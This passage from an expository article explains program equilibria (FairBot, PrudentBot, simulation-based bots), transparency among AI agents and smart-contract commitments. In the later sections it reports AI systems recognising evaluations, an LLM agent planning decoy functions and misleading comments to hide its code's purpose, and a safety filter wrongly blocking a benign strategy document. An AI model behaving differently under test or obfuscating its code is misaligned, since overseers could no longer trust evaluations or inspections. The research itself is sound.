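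Step 2 doesn't work for every statement. If the axioms could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", then by Löb's theorem they could also prove that 1 = 2. Step 2 works for C because the programs respond to a proof of C by making C true.

The same reasoning does not show that two FairBots defect, because a FairBot defects when its search fails, not when it finds a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also examine the opposite program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot and never takes advantage of a program that cooperates with it. This happens because Löb's theorem now applies to the statement "both programs defect". Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions may face a similar problem when they open their inner workings to each other. Before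 doing so, institutions that cooperate unless they have evidence that the other side will defect should consider switching to a policy of cooperating when they have evidence that the other side will cooperate.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A company facing FairBot in the slot trade can therefore get 2 with a program that cooperates, but at most 1 with a program that defects. Differences in comments or spacing no longer matter, and Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages and, within limits, different axioms.

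### The limits of proof

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that each search all proofs of up to *k* characters still cooperate if *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small, neither finds a proof, and both defect.

The search can be extremely slow. If a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that programs can try promising proofs first, and that two FairBots that started with the right one would finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs. In 2022, they left open the problem of building two FairBots that could find a proof on an ordinary computer.

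FairBot also defects when it cannot prove that the other program will cooperate, even if that program would have cooperated. This gives programmers a reason to write code that others can easily analyse, which Critch and colleagues consider an advantage. But requiring a proof may rule out many AI agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

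Another weakness is that FairBot cooperates with programs that always transfer their slot, so it gets 2 from them when it could get 3 by keeping its own. A company that faces FairBot also gets 2 whether it submits another FairBot or a program that always transfers its slot, so it has no reason to avoid the simpler program. If many companies choose the simpler program, a company whose program always keeps its slot can earn 3 against each of them.

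Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. To prove the second condition, it needs an extra axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic contains no contradictions. This is because contradictory axioms would prove everything, including that a program that always defects will cooperate, and FairBot would then cooperate with that program.

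### Programs that simulate each other

A small amount of randomness can also stop two programs from running each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program acts against it, and copies that action.

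Suppose both companies submit this program. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on, until one of these runs cooperates outright. Each earlier run then copies the move of the run it started, so A's original program cooperates too. B's program cooperates for the same reason. Both companies therefore transfer their slots every time, even if ε is very small.

Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain continues beyond *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as *n* grows. The program therefore halts with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average.

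A company in the slot trade could instead submit a program that always keeps its slot. It would get 3 if the other company's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε. Otherwise, the FairBot matches the program and keeps its slot too, so both companies get 1. The average is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2.

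Cooperating only some of the time doesn't help either. If a program transfers its slot with probability *q*, the ε-grounded FairBot transfers with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Since a transfer costs the company that makes it 1 and gives the other company 2, the first program's average payoff is

1 − *q* + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff increases with *q* and reaches its maximum of 2 when *q* = 1. If ε is exactly 1/2, the payoff is 2 whatever the program does. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium when ε is above 0 and at most 1/2. The upper limit on ε depends on the game's payoffs. It is 2/3 in the game used in Oesterheld (2022), which pays 4 to a lone defector and 3 to each player for mutual cooperation.

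A lower ε makes defection less profitable but requires more computation:

| ε | Average number of runs when two ε-grounded FairBots meet | Payoff of a program that always defects against one | Payoff of the ε-grounded FairBot in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

*Robust program equilibrium* compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The program uses a simulation in place of the previous round. The paper turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and shows that the resulting programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

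Long chains can be a problem if the other side has limited time. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to a second and defects if it has no answer by then. Such a program can cooperate, but it will defect whenever the chain takes longer than that to run.

The post also describes a way to avoid nested simulations by testing how the opponent treats a program that always cooperates. This fails because the opponent can read the code of whatever it faces, so it can cooperate with the test program and then defect in the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by simulating its opponent against the ε-grounded FairBot itself, so the simulation looks the same to the opponent as the real game.

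### Three or more players

With two or more opponents, simulations can multiply instead of dying out. If each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of its opponents, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Each program could instead simulate one opponent at random, but it may be unable to tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which player 1 has to punish whoever defects first. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3.

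Their solution is to let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it makes an opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in each earlier round by giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start, then responds to the moves it sees. A simulated program is always in an earlier round than the program simulating it, so the process must end.

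Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs repeat them all, the average running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs always halt. Cooper and colleagues show that if the programs store and reuse the results, the average is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks, provided that the programs' own rules for choosing moves are reasonably fast.

With shared randomness, a full folk theorem holds for these programs. For any number of players, they can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimum, including outcomes that require a joint lottery. The random numbers must come from a source that no player can manipulate.

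If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation can no longer sustain every outcome that copy-matching can. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also try to steal. The first two to do so, in numerical order, get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can instead hire a lawyer. If at least two do this, each of the three gets 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone cannot prevent a theft.

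Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, but only if they hire lawyers at the same time. With shared randomness, their programs can coordinate this, and all three pirates cooperate. Without it, pirate 1 can submit a program that steals with probability 3/4, using its random numbers in such a way that each of the other programs notices with a probability of at most 3/4. Suppose that both respond to what they see by hiring lawyers:

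- With probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, both hire a lawyer, and pirate 1 gets 9.
- With probability 7/16, at most one does. Pirate 1 then gets 14 if it steals and 10 if it doesn't, for an average of 13.

Pirate 1 averages 10.75 overall, more than the 10 from cooperating. The others could respond by stealing instead, but pirate 1 comes first in the order and would still average more than 10.

Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. The result covers programs that use each other's code only by running it, and that do not run forever in response to certain moves by another program. Copy-matching programs can sustain full cooperation, because if one pirate submits a different program, both of the others are certain to notice.

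Shared randomness is not always necessary. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem without it for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's move. The slot trade is one of these games.

In some other games, running a program more than once is enough for cooperation. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program first runs player 2's program as a simulation and sends the $3 only if the simulation returns $4.

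One simulation isn't enough, because player 2 could submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It would pass the test with probability 3/4 and then receive $3 on average, for an overall average of $2.25 instead of $2. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the $4, player 2 can no longer gain by cheating. Researchers don't yet know exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without shared randomness.

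### Comparing the programs

The table below shows the programs' payoffs against different opponents in the slot trade, assuming FairBot and PrudentBot have enough time to find the relevant proofs.

| Program | Identical copy | Same program with a changed comment | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
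| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε | 2 |

Copy-matching takes by far the least computation, since it only compares two files, and nobody can exploit it. But it is only useful to players who can agree on a text. FairBot and PrudentBot are also safe from exploitation and can cooperate with programs that are worded differently, but they need opponents whose code they can analyse. The ε-grounded FairBot only needs to be able to run the other program, so it works even with a neural network that nobody understands. However, it has a small risk of cooperating with a defector, and each simulation could require a lot of computation if the programs are AI agents that run on large models.

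Companies' programs can cooperate even if one uses proofs and the other uses simulations. Oesterheld (2022) showed that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot will, so Löb's theorem applies as before. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with both. Because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to accept proof that it *probably* defects against such a program. Copy-matching programs do not cooperate with any of these.

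Looser ways of comparing texts can be worse than exact matching. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs only checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the words they looked for but defected.

No program is best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that exact text and cooperates with every other program. The first program would get at most 1 from this opponent, while a different program that always defects would get 3. In the divorce example, the flexible lawyer was never worse than the alternatives only because the example had so few kinds of lawyer.

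All of these programs also require that the code the other side sees is complete and is the code that actually runs. Even then, researchers have not agreed on a definition of a "robust" program equilibrium, as Oesterheld acknowledges in the interview. One unresolved question is how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. The ε-grounded FairBot would defect against it slightly less than 5% of the time, whereas FairBot would defect every time because it could not prove that the opponent would cooperate.

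## What AI agents can learn about one another in practice

Unlike the programs in the previous section, agents that run on large language models can rarely read everything that determines the other side's move. Much of such an agent's behaviour depends on the weights of a neural network, which can number in the billions and which many developers keep secret. The agent also acts on instructions from its principal, who may want to keep them private. Another company might know only which model the agent uses, or how it behaved in a few tests.

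Publishing an agent's weights would be of limited help to other agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why one neural network cannot practically take another's weights as input. First, the network receiving the weights has to be very large, and if each network must take in the other's weights, both have to keep growing. Second, weights describe behaviour poorly. Reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and networks trained from different starting points can behave alike with completely different weights. Copy-matching would treat such networks as different, just as it does programs with different comments. A program that simulates its opponent avoids this problem, but it needs a complete copy of the other agent, including its private instructions.

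### Acting on a belief about the other side

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models agents with partial information about each other. Both players choose from the same known list of programs. Each program receives a belief about the other program rather than the other's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on the list. In the slot trade, for instance, B's program might receive the belief that A's program is copy-matching with probability 0.7 and always keeps its slot with probability 0.3.

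A "transparency map" determines what belief each program produces about itself. Under full transparency, that belief assigns probability 1 to the program actually submitted. With no transparency, every program produces the same belief, so submitting a program amounts to choosing a move in the original game.

Between these extremes, it matters whether the belief reveals anything about how the other program will *behave*. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program it was going to submit and whatever belief that program will receive, it could switch to a program that makes any move it likes and still produces the same belief on the other side. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which players don't choose their programs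 or moves at random.)

Suppose both companies' programs transfer their slots in equilibrium. Company A could replace its program with one that looks the same to B's program but keeps the slot. B's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still transfer, and A would get 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome in which a player would gain by changing its own move. Conversely, any equilibrium of the original game is still available, because players can submit programs that always make the same move.

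In the slot trade, if even one company has undetectable deviations, both programs keep their slots in any such equilibrium. If A has them, A's program must keep its slot. B would then get 0 from a program that transfers its slot and at least 1 from one that always keeps it, so B's program keeps its slot too.

Many realistic signals could fail in this way. Knowing which model A's agent runs on is of little use to B if A can secretly instruct the agent to keep its slot. Test results have a similar weakness, because an agent can behave well on the test inputs and differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters opportunism only if the agent cannot tell the real interaction from a test. This is already a concern, because some AI systems recognise evaluations.

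### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem gives a condition under which transparency is useless, but it doesn't determine how much transparency is enough. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a library of eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
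| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a test program that copies the opponent's move |

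DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on proof length. As in the slot trade, both agents get 2 if they both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3. Here, though, both get 0 if they both defect, and a lone cooperator gets −1.

Under full transparency, some equilibria among these programs have full cooperation and others have none. In another, both players cooperate with probability 11/18. These results come from calculating every equilibrium, including those in which players choose their programs at random.

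One way to see which equilibrium a population would reach is to simulate it with replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 simulated populations, each starting with a random mix of programs, ended up cooperating fully, most of them as a mixture of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. If a third of a population were DupocBot and the rest CooperateBot, DefectBot would get 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each DupocBot. Its average would be 2, the same as the others. With a larger share of CooperateBots, DefectBot would average more than the others.

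In a less transparent version, each program considers every opponent it might be facing and adds up the probabilities it assigns to those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its "caution". For example, a program with a caution of 0.8 defects if the total is 0.7.

The experiment used two kinds of signal about an agent's opponent. Behavioural signals make the agent's belief favour programs whose moves are similar to the actual opponent's, and syntactic signals make it favour programs whose code has a similar structure. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, from 0 to 1. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, to the nearest step of 0.01.

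| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. An agent at that point is still about as uncertain as if its opponent were equally likely to be any of three programs. At a caution of 0.5 and a transparency of 0.14, its uncertainty is closer to that of six equally likely programs out of the eight.

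Below the transparency threshold, simulated populations nearly always end in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, they instead cycle endlessly between programs and cooperate about 20% of the time. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, although no simulated population above the threshold ended there.

The exact thresholds depend heavily on how the programs use their beliefs. At any transparency above 0, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so a program designed to use this could work out which opponent it faced, but the programs in the experiment only add up probabilities. A caution of 1 requires full transparency because, at any lower level, every belief gives DefectBot at least a tiny probability. Partial transparency also removes DupocBot's protection against exploitation, since DupocBot may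 cooperate because its belief favours the wrong programs.

### What a computer checked, and an open question

Duclaux and colleagues' theory is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checked how each program acts when it plays each of the others. The equilibria and population results come from separate calculations and simulations based on those outcomes.

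One of the checked results shows what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program's code produces the other program. The same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates.

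The outcomes of some other pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot does so only because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and doesn't find one. To cooperate with DBot, DupocBot would have to prove, within the same length limit, that this search fails. Whether such a proof can be short enough is tied to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a set of axioms has no short contradictions.

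In a larger library of twelve programs, 9 of the 78 pairings depend on whether the proofs are short enough. Two of these pairings are in the eight-program library, and the results above assume that their proofs are too long. If the proofs are short enough, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold, because full cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency. Under full transparency, 95.9% of the simulated populations would then cooperate, instead of all of them.

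PrudentBot has the same problem once its proofs have a length limit. It must prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which again means proving that a search fails. Two copies of PrudentBot with the same limit cooperate if short enough proofs exist and defect otherwise.

None of these programs resembles a large language model. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among advanced models too, but their experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't show how to measure the transparency of a real agent, for which nobody has a complete list of the alternatives.

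### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents can cooperate using a signal much simpler than a belief about every possible program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that each observe a single number measuring how different the two agents are. It shows that, with a suitable measure, this number is enough to sustain the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency.

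In the slot trade, for example, each company could give its agent a threshold between 0 and 1. Each agent observes the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and transfers its slot if the total is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always transfer, and each company gets 2.

If company A lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent will transfer 80% of the time, but B's agent will also detect a difference and transfer only 90% of the time. A saves 0.2 by transferring less often and loses 0.2 because B's agent does too, so it gains nothing. If the measure counted every difference double, A would save 0.3 and lose 0.4 from the same change. Cooperation therefore depends on how strongly the signal responds to a deviation, compared with how much the deviator saves.

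Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar threshold for agents that learn. Each agent has one numerical parameter, which it repeatedly adjusts in whichever direction increases its own payoff. An agent with parameter *a*, facing one with parameter *b*, cooperates with probability σ(*a* + γ*b*), where σ converts any number into a probability. The "coupling" γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's parameter.

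In the slot trade, suppose both parameters start near 0, so that each agent cooperates about half the time. If A's agent raises its parameter slightly, it becomes more likely to transfer by a small amount *x*, and B's agent becomes more likely to transfer by γ*x*. A loses *x* and gains 2γ*x*, so it comes out ahead if γ is above 0.5. In that case, both agents start learning to cooperate, even though each is trying to increase only its own payoff.

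Agents that learn to cooperate in small steps may not end up at an equilibrium. If the coupling γ is 0.6 and parameters can range from −5 to 5, two agents that both reach 5 nearly always cooperate, and each gets about 2. If one of them jumped to −5, it would cooperate 12% of the time and the other agent 88% of the time, which would raise the first agent's payoff to about 2.64. If γ were 1, the same jump would reduce its payoff to 1.5. Todorov and colleagues therefore test separately whether learning ends at an equilibrium.

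They also let a small neural network learn the coupling, meaning how strongly agents respond to each other. The agents learned to cooperate when the coupling started above the threshold, but did not reliably do so when it started at zero. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, mention an earlier study by Hutter in which agents that were transparent to each other also failed to learn cooperation. If this also holds for large models, access to each other's internals will not produce cooperation unless their training first makes them respond to what they find there. But these experiments are far from that setting, since the agents have full access to each other's parameters and play very small games.

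### Keeping some information private

Agents may also want to hide information for legitimate reasons. If company A reveals how much it needs a slot, for example, B may demand a higher price. But if neither side reveals anything, they may miss a trade that would benefit both.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models agents that can commit to revealing private information only if the other agent's commitments meet certain conditions, such as revealing its own information and not using what it learns to demand a better deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under some conditions, such agents can reach outcomes that are efficient given everyone's private information, without a mediator. The model assumes that agents can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A language model's unsupported statement about what its principal wants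 wouldn't satisfy this assumption, because the statement could be false.

### Language models that read and write programs

Agents can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by having a language model write a short program that acts for them. The other side can then inspect the program instead of the model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well language models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84.2%, which suggests the model was following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step helped the other models a great deal, with Mistral Small improving from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that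 use randomness were harder to predict.

These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But the task is easier than the one an agent faces in a program game. The models had to make a yes-or-no prediction about a very simple opponent, whereas an agent deciding whether to cooperate must predict how the other program will respond to *its own* program, whose behavior may in turn depend on the other program.

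In the next experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. They did this ten times, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while playing. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score cooperatively, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their score.

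All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the results, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, where agents collect coins on a grid and can hurt the opponent by taking coins of its colour, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

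The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied more on the history of moves, often using variants of tit for tat. Although these agents could read each other's code, much of their cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which a single-slot trade would not offer.

Readable code can also mislead. In the coin game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this with a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it produced had neither, but it gave bland names to the functions that made the prediction. An opponent that looked only at names and comments would learn little, so it would have to trace what the code does.

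Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The agents worked separately, and their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, the programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Checking for similarity is more flexible than copy-matching, but the instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. A defector could easily pass these tests. The instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which could by itself explain why cooperation continued once it started.

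Lin and colleagues had o4-mini read another agent's program and write the best response to it, then improve that response using test results. In three simple games, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. In a harder task, which required two agents to collect food together, their performance remained unstable. The agents' interests were fully aligned in every task, so the experiments show that models can use code to coordinate, but they do not show whether code can make a self-interested agent's promise credible.

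### Strategies written in prose

If a language model will interpret the other side's program anyway, the strategy can be written in ordinary language. Glass (2026) tested this in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* with nine strategies written as short documents. In each round, one player is the "dictator" and either splits 60 units equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies.

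Each pair of players plays two rounds, with each as the dictator once. Together these form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs reflect the assumption that extra units matter less the more a player already has:

| One player's total payoff | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| Player shares | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Player takes | 7.55 | 4.11 |

"Mirror" scored highest. It shares if and only if the other player would share with it, so it is essentially a prose version of FairBot. "Cooperation coalition", which takes from defectors and also from players who share with everyone, came a close second. "Chivalry", which treats other players as they would treat someone who always shares, came third. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Each of the bottom six strategies was weakly dominated by another strategy in the tournament.

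Glass found two stable populations under strong selection pressure. About 80% of random starting mixes led to a population split evenly among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a similar conditional strategy, with unconditional sharers almost gone. The rest led to the other, in which Chivalry protected unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who would exploit them.

Prose avoids some of the brittleness of code, because a reader can recognise the same policy in different words. The judges also largely agreed, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 matching 79 and 78 of Claude Opus 4.6's original 81 decisions. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. Fable 5's safety filters also wrongly flagged the Chivalry document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight decisions, so another model had to make them.

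When Mirror meets itself, the documents do not determine the result, because mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with them. Löb's theorem determines the result for two FairBots, whereas here the judge chose sharing. As Glass points out, that choice reflects the judge's disposition and is not a property of the strategy, so companies using Mirror would need to know how their judge resolves such cases.

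The game is also unusually favourable to cooperation. A dictator who shares gives up 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. In the slot trade, the gain is only twice the loss. Glass's rules also banned secret signals for identifying allied strategies.

More importantly, the judge carries out each strategy as written, whereas a company could publish a cooperative document and privately give its agent different instructions. The other side could not detect this, however well it understood the document. To rely on the document, it needs evidence that the agent is running the published strategy, or a device that limits what the agent can do.

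## Smart contracts as limits on an agent's future moves

An agent that publishes its strategy can still do something else, but a smart contract can make that impossible. Once the agent has placed an asset under the contract's control, the code determines what happens to that asset. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes smart contracts as programs that keep records, transfer funds and respond to queries. Other contracts can read these programs, and even the person who deployed one cannot change it afterwards.

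Suppose the data centre in the slot trade represents each slot as a token on a blockchain and gives the computing time to whoever holds the token. A's agent can put its Monday token into a contract that will send the token to company B at noon. Even if the agent had secret instructions to keep the slot, it could not follow them, because it no longer controls the token.

This only works for things that the blockchain controls. If the data centre keeps its bookings in an ordinary database, a contract cannot transfer the slot. At most, it can hold money and pay it out according to a data feed that reports outside events. Even with tokens, a contract cannot stop company A from slowing the data centre on Monday by flooding it with other jobs. The theory of such contracts also assumes that they run as written, but some have bugs, and the people who run a blockchain have occasionally changed its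 records.

### Removing moves from the game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats a contract as a limit that a player places on its own future moves. The paper represents a game as a tree that shows every position the game can reach, the moves available there and the payoffs at the end. A player that deploys a contract cuts some of its own branches off the tree. It must leave itself at least one move at every position and make the same cuts at positions it cannot tell apart. Contracts that rule out the same moves count as the same contract, even if their code differs, and a contract that rules out nothing is equivalent to no contract.

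Deploying a contract is therefore an extra move at the start of the game. The player chooses a cut, the others see it, and everyone plays the game that remains. To predict the result, we can work backwards from the end of the tree, assuming that each player picks its best move at every position where it moves.

An agent can benefit from removing some of its own future moves. In the first section, B's agent made an empty threat to ruin both slots unless A's agent gave up its slot. A contract that forces B's agent to ruin the slots if A's agent refuses makes the threat credible. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) gives a starker example, in which one player can hand over or keep a coin and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. The first player keeps the coin if there is no contract, but hands it over if the second player has a contract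 that retaliates automatically.

### One contract, then two

A single contract is equivalent to a Stackelberg commitment, which cannot produce cooperation in the slot trade if both agents act at noon, as the first section showed. But one contract is enough if its owner moves second. Suppose B's agent acts in the morning and A's agent acts at noon, after seeing what B's agent did. The day before, A's agent deploys a contract that prevents A's agent from keeping its slot if B's agent transfers, and from transferring if B's agent keeps. B's agent now gets 2 by transferring and 1 by keeping, so it transfers, and both companies get 2. Taking turns failed in the first section only because the second agent could not bind itself in advance.

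If the agents move at the same time, they need two contracts. B's agent has three possible contracts: one that rules out keeping, one that rules out transferring, and one that rules out nothing. A's agent deploys its contract first, but that contract can respond differently to each of the three. Suppose it implements the rule "I cooperate if and only if your contract commits you to cooperate":

| Contract that B's agent deploys | Response of A's contract | What B's agent does | Payoffs (A, B) |
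|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out keeping | Transfer | Transfers | 2, 2 |
| Rules out transferring | Keep | Keeps | 1, 1 |
| Rules out nothing | Keep | Keeps | 1, 1 |

B's agent does best by ruling out keeping its slot, so both slots change hands. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how it will respond to each strategy the follower might choose. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that giving each player in a two-player game a contract, in a fixed order, always produces this kind of equilibrium. The fixed order also prevents the contradictions that arose when two retailers each pledged to undercut the other.

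One contract must respond to the other. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two players who can each restrict their own actions but cannot sign binding agreements. It finds that the outcomes these players can bring about are generically inefficient, meaning that for nearly all payoffs some other outcome would be better for both.

Even in the slot trade, the agent that commits first has an advantage if its contract can use random numbers. A's contract could respond to a cooperative contract from B by transferring A's slot only slightly more than half the time. B would still average slightly more than 1 by cooperating, while A would average almost 2.5, so nearly all the gains from the trade would go to A.

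### Dividing ten units

The first mover's advantage is easier to see when the agents are dividing a fixed amount. Suppose B's agent proposes how to split 10 units, in whole numbers, and A's agent accepts or rejects the split. If A's agent rejects it, both get nothing. Without contracts, A's agent accepts anything above 0, so B's agent offers it 1 and keeps 9.

If A's agent can deploy a contract that rejects any offer below 9, B's agent has to choose between keeping 1 unit and getting nothing, so it offers 9. But if B's agent has already deployed a contract that offers 1 whatever A's agent does, a contract that rejects low offers would only make A lose that 1 unit.

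| Contracts | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| Only A's agent has one | 9 | 1 |
| Both have one, A's agent commits first | 9 | 1 |
| Both have one, B's agent commits first | 1 | 9 |

With smaller units, the first to commit could take even more.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which some people could commit in advance to rejecting low offers. This put them in the same strategic position as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They used this power, but less than theory predicts, and they demanded less than people who actually made such offers. Whether AI agents would show the same restraint presumably depends on their training and instructions.

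The reasoning behind the cooperative contract and the greedy one is the same. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a method for finding the best commitment in a two-player game if the player who commits first can respond to the other's action:

1. Pick the outcome that is best for the player who is committing.
2. For every other action the opponent could take, commit to the response that hurts the opponent most.
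3. If the opponent cannot gain by refusing, use this commitment. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the next-best outcome.

In the slot trade, the best outcome for A is to get both slots. B's agent would refuse this because it leaves B with 0, and the agent can always secure 1 by keeping its slot. The next-best outcome for A is mutual cooperation, which B's agent accepts because the alternative is worth only 1. In the division, B's agent can secure nothing by itself, so the method leaves it with next to nothing. A contract of this kind therefore leads to a fair outcome only if the other side has a good fallback, or if every available outcome it would accept is fair.

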